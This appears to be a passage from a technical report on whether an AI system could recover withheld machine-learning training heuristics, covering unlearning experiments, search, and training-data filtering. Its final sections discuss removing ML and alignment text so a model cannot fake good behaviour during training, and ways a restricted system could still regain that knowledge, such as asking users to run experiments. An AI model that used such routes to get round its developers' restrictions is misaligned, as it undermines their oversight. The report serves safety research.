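| Polar Express coefficients | Derived after the search | Selected, once you choose ℓ and the number of steps |
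| The factor √(A/B) | Derived | Selected, if you limit the change in each layer's outputs |
| AdamW for the output layer | Trial | Permitted |

The speedrun is good evidence that Muon trains small language models quickly, but it would be equally good evidence if nobody had ever mentioned the spectral norm. The derivation shows that people could reach the central step without having seen it succeed, as Carlson's group did nine years earlier. That matters more for recoverability than the speedrun does, even if Shumaylov and colleagues are right that the spectral norm isn't the reason Muon works.

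A derivation of this kind leaves a short list of candidates. A system that has derived the updates for the three norms still has to decide whether to average before or after the transformation, whether to use Nesterov's version of momentum, and whether to treat the output layer separately. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, each needing its own learning-rate search. Testing them is far less work than inventing an optimizer from nothing, but it is still necessary. Tuddenham's group had the right transformation in 2022, but its optimizer still performed worse than SGD.

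## Withholding a heuristic to see whether it can be recovered

The judgements so far about what a system could recover are predictions. You can check one directly by removing the heuristic from a capable solver's knowledge, leaving the mathematics, and seeing what the solver produces. Nobody appears to have done this for warmup, Adam's defaults, pre-norm or any other optimizer heuristic. The closest experiment made language models forget classic computer-science algorithms. It shows that the test is feasible but that its results are easy to misread.

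### What to remove and what to keep

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed this kind of test for science in general. Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge from a model. In Yang's proposal, a model unlearns a theorem or algorithm, then tries to derive it again from permitted axioms and tools, and a proof checker or hidden tests check whether it succeeded. Yang also wants to remove the result's "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, supporting lemmas and chains of facts that lead back to it. The position paper reports no experiment.

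To withhold warmup, you would have to remove the rule, including its name, its code and the formula from "Attention Is All You Need", along with explanations such as the variance argument behind RAdam. The largest part, and the easiest to overlook, is the papers that use warmup without explaining it, because a single table of settings that lists 2,000 warmup steps reveals the rule.

But applying Yang's closure literally here would delete the descent lemma, because the lemma leads to warmup in one line if the curvature falls. The solver would then have nothing to work with. A more practical rule is to delete whatever people wrote because of the heuristic and keep the mathematics that would exist without it. Under this rule, trust-region methods and the damped Newton method stay, but the premise that curvature falls with the loss gap is removed because theorists introduced it to explain warmup.

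The same rule helps when a model reconstructs a deleted fact from related facts, as models did in several studies Yang cites. Reconstruction is a failure when the goal is to delete private data. In this test, it counts as a recovery if the model derives warmup from the descent lemma, but as a leak if the model gets warmup from a leftover table of settings.

The cleanest way to withhold a heuristic is to filter it out of the training data and train a new model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) considered this for algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* but judged it prohibitively expensive. A cutoff date is a cruder filter. A model trained only on text from before 2015 would know the damped Newton method but not the warmup papers from the groups of He, Goyal and Vaswani. It would still know a lot of machine learning, which would make warmup easier to recover.

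An earlier cutoff also removes some of the mathematics. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on historical text, with a cutoff after Cauchy's gradient descent but before the work of Levenberg, Robbins and Monro, and Polyak. Its developers checked for leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, because a correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data.

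Filtering could also make a model more or less inventive for reasons unrelated to warmup. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models to propose materials and DNA sequences, then tested them on targets newer than the models' knowledge. Models made more exact discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once, and a filter could change that proportion. A good control is a second model trained on data with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

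### Three conditions and four scores

The solver should attempt the problem under three conditions:

1. **Proof only.** It has the retained mathematics and a description of the problem, but no data.
2. **Proof with supplied measurements.** It also gets numbers that somebody else recorded, such as the sharpness during a training run, and can't ask for more.
3. **Proof with its own training runs.** It can train networks within a fixed budget.

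If the solver finds the rule only when given measurements, it lacked a fact about neural networks. If it needs its own runs, it had to search for the rule, and a random search should get the same budget for comparison. If the random search does equally well, the solver's mathematics didn't help.

Learning-rate decay shows what measurements can add. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) derives schedules from a model of how the loss falls, and finds that the best schedule decays late for hard tasks and early for easy ones. A solver limited to proof could at best describe both cases, and would have to measure the task's difficulty to choose between them.

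Direction, form, scaling and constants should get separate scores. For warmup, the scoring could look like this:

| Part | What earns credit | First condition where success is plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | A low start and a rise, because curvature falls | Proof only, as an "if" statement; measurements settle it |
| Form | Any rise that trains as well as a straight line | Supplied measurements |
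| Scaling | A longer warmup for longer runs at high peak rates | Its own runs |
| Constants | A length that does as well as the best tuned one, within the variation between random seeds | Its own runs |

The solver gets no credit for naming 4,000 steps. Uzunoglu and colleagues distinguish arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, from systematic facts, such as which of two decimals is larger, which you can work out without having seen them. The number 4,000 is close to arbitrary, so a solver that produces it when given only the proof has probably remembered it.

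The test also needs to count wrong answers. Uzunoglu and colleagues show that a model that proposes plausible but unsettled statements will produce false ones as well as true ones. If each proposal has a 10% to 50% chance of being true, the model produces on average between one and nine false proposals for every true one. A solver that lists twenty schedules, including warmup, hasn't recovered warmup unless it can also identify it as the right one. The simplest remedy is to accept only one final answer per attempt.

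### A mock protocol for warmup

Asking the solver to "design a learning-rate schedule" already gives away that the rate should change. It is safer to describe a function with many parameters, give the solver access to noisy gradients, and ask for a complete procedure that reaches a low value in 10,000 steps. If the solver never considers changing the step size, you can say in a second prompt that this is allowed and record that as a hint.

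For the second condition, you could give the solver three sheets of measurements in random order, each in a fresh session. These numbers are made up:

| Sheet | Sharpness at steps 0, 200 and 500 | Stability limit 2/S | What curvature recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 400, 100, 50 | 0.005, 0.02, 0.04 | Start below 0.005, then raise the rate |
| Constant | 100, 100, 100 | 0.02 throughout | No reason for warmup |
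| Rising | 50, 100, 400 | 0.04, 0.02, 0.005 | Start higher, then lower the rate |

A solver that remembers warmup may recommend it for all three sheets and get only one right. A solver that guesses at random among raising, lowering and holding the rate has a 1 in 27 chance of getting all three right. The real measurements should come from a run with a low learning rate, since sharpness responds to the rate.

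For the third condition, the budget should depend on how many settings matter. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how close the best of M random trials comes to the optimum. If γ settings matter near the optimum, the gap shrinks as M^(−2/γ), ignoring differences between random seeds. In their example, 100 trials with two such settings come as close to the optimum as about 14 trials with one or 858 with three. Warmup involves at least the peak rate, the length of the rise and the start of the decay. If all three matter, a budget of 100 trials would make random search look worse than it is and could also cause a solver with the right idea to fail.

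### Making language models forget algorithms

Zhao and colleagues tested Yang's idea on 20 algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for shortest paths and Strassen's fast matrix multiplication. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each algorithm, they trained a model to give readable answers to questions about it without revealing how it works. They then gave the model programming problems that required an equally fast method. The model could run code and got feedback on failed attempts, by default from a copy of itself.

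Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each of three levels of help. The table gives the average success rate and, in brackets, the number of algorithms solved at least once.

| Model after unlearning | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

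Without hints, the models never recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching, which Yang had suggested as a pilot. They mostly recovered the simpler ones. Feedback raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate from 20.5% to 30.1%, and feedback from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. The number of algorithms it recovered stayed at ten, so feedback helped it succeed more often on algorithms it could already recover.

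Zhao and colleagues treat these success rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent, because some knowledge probably survived the unlearning. Dijkstra's algorithm is the clearest case. After unlearning, Gemma still revealed knowledge of it in about 26% of test questions and solved 88% of the problems. Even a model that revealed nothing on such questions might still remember the code, because the unlearning used questions about each algorithm and left out the programming problems.

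The bound isn't strict, because unlearning can also damage a model. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to an average of 68% after unlearning, and to 46% in the version that had unlearned how to invert the Burrows–Wheeler transform, a step in some compression programs. That version never recovered the algorithm without a hint. It solved 48% of the problems when given step-by-step instructions, so it could still write the program, but its ability to invent one may have suffered.

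Before unlearning, even with step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved the problems for Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every edge of a network once. After unlearning, it solved 18.8% of them with those hints and none without. The failure without hints is poor evidence about missing knowledge, because the model had also failed when it had both the knowledge and the hints. An optimizer experiment should therefore also test a model that still knows the heuristic, and give the solver similar problems that it ought to manage. A failure to derive warmup is informative only if the solver can derive, say, Adam's bias correction when that is withheld instead.

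The prompts also contained a little hindsight. In an example for Dijkstra's algorithm, the model must invent a method whose running time grows as the square of the number of points, which reveals that such a method exists and roughly how fast it is.

### Recognition by the solver and the judge

Zhao and colleagues also lowered the scores with a much simpler intervention, which left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing the words in an algorithm's name. Across four models, two of them with about 30 billion parameters, the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. The models still solved 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, down from 98.8%, so the names mostly helped them retrieve the method more reliably. Blocking the word "warmup" would be an easy pilot for the full experiment, though a model that can't write the word may still have the rule memorized.

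Recognizing a historical episode also affects how a model judges it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two theories reinterpreted an older one. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names and 48% of the time when the names were disguised, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used only five episodes, and in one of them, Einstein's break with Lorentz's aether, the model was always right even with disguised names.

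A model that judges proposals about warmup might reward a vague one because it resembles the famous rule. To prevent this, you can convert each proposal into a list of learning rates, mix in decoys, and test them all in training runs, so that the judge only has to check the reasoning.

Testing models on newer discoveries removes the need for unlearning, but it doesn't rule out that they remember the answer. In *InquiTree* (2026), research agents did worse on papers published after their knowledge cutoff than on earlier ones, which suggests that memory had helped them on the earlier papers. The comparison covers only 30 papers, and some of the cutoff dates are estimates. *IdeaScientist* (2026) made a quick check for leaks by giving each of five models the titles of ten later papers and asking what the papers contained, but it acknowledges that some contamination may remain. Warmup is too old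 to test this way with current models, but a newly published heuristic would work well if you test the solver before the next model is trained on it.

### Finding warmup by search

When a search uses no language model, the heuristic can't come from memorized text, so the search gives cleaner evidence about recovery by experiment. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning programs from 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school. It excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Starting from empty programs, the search found a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, and later searches found normalized gradients and weight averaging.

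Learning-rate decay appeared only in an experiment that started from an existing algorithm and rewarded fast training. The summary of the discoveries doesn't include warmup. The searches also required a lot of computation. Each processor core evaluated 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and a typical search used 100 to 1,000 processes for five days. If each process used one core, a typical search evaluated between about 90 billion and 4 trillion programs.

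Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, did find warmup. They used AdamW to train a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and an 8-million-parameter language model, with random schedules from eight families. Seven families had warmup built in. The eighth left the starting rate, peak position and curve shape free, and its best schedules still had a substantial warmup. Across the families, warmup took up 10–30% of training.

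Every curve in that eighth family has a peak, so many of them rise at first by chance. Linear regression, whose curvature is fixed, provides a control. The best possible schedule there has no warmup, and the same search found schedules with very little, so it could avoid much warmup where it didn't help.

Naganuma and colleagues suggest that such a search might have revealed warmup much earlier, since people have trained networks like their image classifier for decades. But their searches took over 10 million runs for the image classifier and over a million for the language model, and still didn't cover the eighth family well. That family didn't match the others even with ten times as many samples, because few random curves both start and end near zero. A solver that already suspected a low start could skip most of those runs, and the third condition would measure how many it skipped.

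### Recovering pre-norm from small models

Lourie and colleagues come closest to recovering one of this report's test cases. They asked whether small experiments could settle where to put normalization layers, a question they say took the field nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to answer.

The main finding is that results from small models are reliable only after a lot of tuning. No regular relation between size and loss was visible with 4 or 16 random configurations per model size. It appeared with 64 and became accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the choice of configuration. The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

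For the comparison, they trained these numbers of models:

| | 4 million parameters | 34 million | 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 511 | 512 | 128 |
| Pre-norm | 128 | 128 | 128 |

By the researchers' conversion, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. All 1,535 runs together use about as much as 4.6 runs at a billion. The researchers also lowered the learning rate separately from eight points in each run, which roughly doubles the total compute.

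Post-norm was harder to tune at every size, although it had four times as many trials at the two smaller ones. Pre-norm reached lower losses over the tested range. The forecast for larger models is less certain because it depends on the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of size or data removes. If both placements have the same irreducible loss, pre-norm stays ahead, but if each has its own, the fitted curves cross and post-norm reaches lower losses at sizes beyond those tested.

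Lourie and colleagues choose pre-norm because it is easier to tune and does better where they have data. That reading is sensible, but they already knew what the field had decided, and someone who didn't might have called the result unresolved. In a blind test, the researchers would have to choose between the two ways of fitting the curves before seeing the results.

The solvers also started with a lot of knowledge. Every model used AdamW, a warmup of between 0.1% and 12.5% of the main run, and Llama's architecture. The search ranges for the learning rate, the betas and weight decay were centred on familiar values. Warmup matters most here, because Xiong and colleagues had found that post-norm may train badly without it. A solver given neither warmup nor pre-norm might have seen post-norm fail and picked pre-norm for that reason alone.

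Most importantly, the experiment began with two candidates, so somebody had already proposed normalizing the signals and thought of both places to do it. The comparison left out Peri-LN, so Lourie and colleagues couldn't have found that placement however many models they trained.

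## What removing machine-learning knowledge would take away

An AI system with knowledge of mathematics but not machine learning is related to STEM AI, a restricted design from 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools to check that it wasn't processing anything else. A model with little knowledge of people should be much worse at tricking them, but could still do valuable work on problems such as protein folding.

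A system that learns science and engineering would also learn machine learning unless developers removed it, which they have good reason to do. A model limited to permitted subjects could still build another model that works on forbidden ones. Its inventions could also make advanced AI easier for everyone to build without making it safer.

*The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, a forum post, argues for removal on different grounds. A model that plans to behave well only during training has to know that it is in training, how SGD works and how deployment will differ. The post therefore proposes leaving out the main AI alignment forums and the machine-learning papers on arXiv. It guesses that this would remove about 80% of the relevant text, and says a model almost certainly couldn't derive the missing information from scratch.

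Removing machine-learning knowledge from a system could plausibly take away facts about one particular model, such as how its developers test it. It is less plausible that this would take away an understanding of SGD. A system that keeps its knowledge of statistics and optimization still has Robbins and Monro's 1951 theorem, and only has to work out that something like it applies to its own training.

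### When removal causes a real loss

Removing a heuristic makes a system worse at training networks only if all of these are true:

1. The system can't derive the heuristic from the mathematics it retains.
2. It can't find the heuristic by the experiments it may run.
3. It trains materially worse networks without the heuristic.

For a heuristic that the system can't derive, you can estimate the loss. Suppose training without it takes s times as much computation as training with it, and n trial runs, each costing a fraction c of the main run, are enough to find it. Going without the heuristic costs an extra s − 1 main runs, and searching for it costs nc. The system can choose the cheaper option, so removal costs it

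min(s − 1, nc)

main runs.

If s is 2 and the search takes 100 trials, each using a thousandth of the main run's compute, removing the knowledge adds 10% to the total compute. If s is 1.05, the system should skip the search and accept the 5% increase. If training fails outright without the heuristic, s is infinite, and the outcome depends on whether the system can search. The formula assumes that the system knows there is something to look for, so the actual increase may be larger. But the system needs to search only once, however many networks it trains afterwards.

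### What a 2026 model could prove

Almost any heuristic is derivable "in principle", because training is arithmetic. Once you fix the network, the data and the random numbers, you can calculate the final loss. You could even derive a 4,000-step warmup by calculating the final loss for every warmup length and comparing the results.

That doesn't help much, because what matters is what a given system can prove with the time and tools it has. Training a network with a million parameters for 10,000 steps on batches of 100 examples takes roughly 6 trillion arithmetic operations. A computer that does a trillion operations a second finishes in six seconds, but a language model that had to write out the sums itself, at a hundred operations a second, would need about 1,900 years.

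The best systems can prove a lot more than they could a year ago. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups, from a test of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. According to the Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, Scientific American reported that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

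Much of this work is still unverified. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

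OpenAI's most ambitious claims are even harder to assess. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes their status after a meeting of mathematicians in late October:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | A Lean proof exists, but it doesn't match the argument in the paper |
| A proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI has released the model's output for experts to study |
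| A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically | The 1,147-page proof is unpublished while five physicists decide what to do with it |

The derivations behind training heuristics are far easier than OpenAI's proofs. Adam's bias correction takes a few lines of statistics, and μP's 1/n rule takes a few lines of algebra. Even if many of the proofs turn out to be wrong, a system this strong could probably do the algebra.

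Without machine-learning knowledge, a system might not find the right question. A model working from a list of problems is given the statement to prove, but nobody would give a restricted system the statement that learning rates should start low. However, several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the October release were too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, and suggested that the model poses problems itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's query about this. If the mathematicians are right, a restricted system might also come up with useful questions about step sizes.

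The release is weak evidence about restricted systems for other reasons too. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9%, but OpenAI hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kind it tends to fail on. The model presumably also learned from machine-learning papers, and a model trained without them might be worse at mathematics.

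### With and without a computer

A system with no computer could derive only conditional advice about the learning rate, but one that can train small networks could do much better. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. On models of up to about 500 million parameters, they adjusted one setting at a time until no change improved the results. They then fitted formulas to the best values of the settings that change with scale, and used the formulas to choose settings for the largest model.

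Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so we can estimate how much compute working at small scale saves. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common guideline called the Chinchilla ratio, the largest model in the study takes about 85 times as much compute to train as the smallest. With eight times as much data, the largest model takes about 680 times as much compute as the smallest model's short run at 20 tokens per parameter. A hundred of those short runs would add about 15% to the compute for the largest model's longer run.

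A system that stopped its trials early to save computation might pick the wrong optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays. The best settings also differ between optimizers. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so a system that rediscovered both would have to tune each separately.

Developers would struggle to allow numerical software but forbid experiments. Fitting a logistic regression to a billion records by SGD uses the same loop as training a network, and six seconds of computation wouldn't stand out in an ordinary engineering project. Even a system with no computer could ask a user to run the trials and report the results.

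Removing machine-learning knowledge has a benefit that the formula leaves out. A system that remembers good settings can use them at once, but one that has to search for them must run experiments that its developers might notice. Large experiments are also easier to control because they need special hardware and leave logs.

### How much the choices are worth

Wen and colleagues measured speedup as the reduction in tokens needed to reach a given loss. The matrix-based optimizers in the table, such as Muon and Soap, multiply the gradient by matrices instead of rescaling each entry separately.

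| Change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Tuning only the learning rate in GPT-3's recipe, at 100 million parameters | up to 2× |
| Replacing tuned AdamW with a matrix-based optimizer, at 0.1 billion parameters | 1.3× to 1.4× |
| The same replacement at 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1× |
| Replacing tuned AdamW with another optimizer that works entry by entry | under 1.2× on average |

The learning rate matters more than the choice between modern optimizers, and it is also the number that theory does least to determine. At 1.2 billion parameters, a run that takes 192 billion tokens with AdamW would take about 175 billion with a matrix-based optimizer. But matrix-based optimizers can need nearly 10% more computation per step, even with good code, which could cancel the benefit of using fewer tokens.

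The gain may not shrink as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes the consistent gains to transferring settings across model sizes. If that is right, a system that lost the transfer rule would also lose much of the optimizer's benefit. The developers of the language model Kimi K2 chose a variant of Muon, so at least one group thought the change was worth making at large scale.

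Even the ranking of optimizers depends on the conditions. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Muon won at lower ratios of data to parameters, but Soap and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio. A benchmark by Andrei Semenov and colleagues, also from 2025, ranked two variants of Adam ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000.

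The AlgoPerf competition supports the view that better optimizers exist but need careful tuning. Wen and colleagues report that matrix-based optimizers and methods that reduce noise, such as Nesterov momentum, brought gains in the competition. A variant of Shampoo won the track that allowed tuning for each task, but Schmidt points out that it relied heavily on that tuning. He also mentions a 2025 guide to training small language models whose developers tried newer optimizers and then went back to AdamW.

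These figures each measure the benefit of adding one improvement when the others are already in place. A system that lost its machine-learning knowledge would lose many improvements at once. If four independent choices each give a 1.2× speedup and tuning the learning rate gives 2×, losing all five makes training take about four times as long. Some heuristics also substitute for each other. Pre-norm, for example, partly replaces warmup, so a system that lacked both might conclude that deep transformers don't work.

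Removing machine-learning knowledge might take away more outside optimization than within it. A system without knowledge of transformers, or of training a network to predict text, would have much more to rediscover than Adam's default settings.

### Explanations filed under numerical optimization

Suppose developers want to delete training heuristics and keep numerical optimization. Schmidt's ICML tutorial shows how mixed up the two are. It teaches the descent lemma, along with a backtracking method that guesses the smoothness L and doubles the guess whenever a step violates the lemma's inequality. It also covers Polyak's step size, which for a convex loss is

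α = (f(w) − f\*)/‖∇f(w)‖².

Any course on numerical optimization could include this material. But the tutorial's slides also justify warmup and gradient clipping from smoothness assumptions, and describe a complete schedule of warmup, constant rate and decay. Deleting the tutorial to remove warmup and clipping would also deprive the system of a good introduction to choosing step sizes.

Once theorists explain a heuristic, readers can learn it from the theory alone. Simon and colleagues compare deep learning with the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics and helped to inspire it. If every engine manual were lost but the physics textbooks survived, readers could still learn that a greater temperature difference lets an engine do more work with the same heat, but they wouldn't learn the best size for a valve. Similarly, a reader of optimization papers could learn that falling curvature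 calls for a rising learning rate without seeing a table of settings.

This problem will grow if Simon and colleagues succeed in developing the theory they want. One of their stated goals is to greatly reduce the need for hyperparameter tuning. Any progress would turn trial-and-error knowledge into mathematics, and a filter for machine learning might miss some of that mathematics.

### Filtering by subject, date and content

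Developers could select what to delete by the subject label on a document, by its date or by what it contains.

| Filter | What it misses | What it removes unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Explanations filed under optimization or statistics | Numerical methods published as machine learning, such as Polar Express |
| Date | Older work that contains the same idea, such as orthogonalized gradients from 2015 | All numerical analysis after the cutoff |
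| Content | Premises from which the heuristic follows | Harmless text that looks similar, such as advice on the first step of a differential-equation solver |

Filtering by subject takes the least effort and is the least precise option. If 100,000 documents reveal a heuristic and the filter removes 80% of them, as the forum post guesses, 20,000 are left. A commenter on the post thought deleting entire sites was too crude and suggested having a language model look for a narrow set of topics instead.

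With a date cutoff, nobody has to decide whether a paper explains a heuristic. But a cutoff for the whole dataset would also remove years of physics and biology. Developers could apply it only to optimization and machine learning, but then recent papers in other sciences would reveal optimizer settings. For example, a biologist who trains a network to analyze images will often name the optimizer and learning rate in the methods section.

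Content filtering has the strongest experimental support. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for language models. According to a University of Oxford summary, the filtering combined keyword lists with a trained classifier and removed about 8–9% of the data. The filtered models did little better than random guessing on a test of hazardous biology. EleutherAI's web page for the project reports that the best filter did no notable damage to unrelated knowledge. A stricter filter lowered the hazardous biology score a bit further but also slightly reduced performance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

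A finer filter might reduce the damage. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents suppresses unwanted abilities just as well and does less harm to wanted ones. Such a filter could in theory delete the slides on warmup from Schmidt's tutorial and leave those on the descent lemma.

But biology may be a misleading guide here, because many of its hazardous facts are laboratory results that a model can't work out from the chemistry that remains after filtering. Filtering should work equally well on the arbitrary parts of training heuristics, such as a β₂ of 0.999. It should work worst on the parts that follow from theory. For example, a model could still derive Adam's bias correction from the formula for an average, even if every statement of the correction were deleted. A system that can run experiments also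 doesn't need the exact constants, since a wide range of values often works.

### What removal could achieve, and its price

Removing machine-learning knowledge would have the most effect on a system that can't run code, can't read outside documents and has no users willing to do experiments for it. Such a system would lose nearly all the measured constants, along with the 2× gain from a tuned learning rate. The loss should also be hard to reverse by accident, since the filtered biology model resisted relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of further training on more than 300 million tokens about it.

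If any of these restrictions fails, removal achieves much less. *is there a safe version of the common crawl* points out that filtering doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in its prompt. This is a bigger weakness for optimizers than for biology, because Adam's update rule and its four default values fit in a short paragraph that a user could supply in seconds. Even without such help, a system that can run code could derive the direction of many heuristics and search for the rest at small scale.

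How much a model would lose depends on how much text machine learning shares with ordinary numerical work. Statisticians fit large regressions with SGD, and engineers optimize designs with automatic differentiation, the technique that computes a network's gradients. A strict filter could make a model worse at helping with either. We can't judge how much worse from the MMLU result, because hazardous biology shares much less text with the rest of science than machine learning shares with numerical optimization.

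Removing machine-learning knowledge would also reduce some of the intended benefits. Neural networks have brought much of the recent progress on protein folding, one of the problems STEM AI is supposed to solve. A system without this knowledge could still reason about proteins, but it would struggle to build or improve the best tools for predicting their shapes.

According to the forum post, removal would probably reduce general ability only slightly, because alignment forums are a tiny part of a training set, but the effect of removing machine-learning papers is less certain. The post suggests removing the knowledge first, checking that the model is safe, and then training a specialized copy on the missing material under close monitoring. Researchers would again have an assistant for machine-learning work. But the copy would know how to train networks, so its developers would have to rely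 on the safety checks and on control over who uses it.
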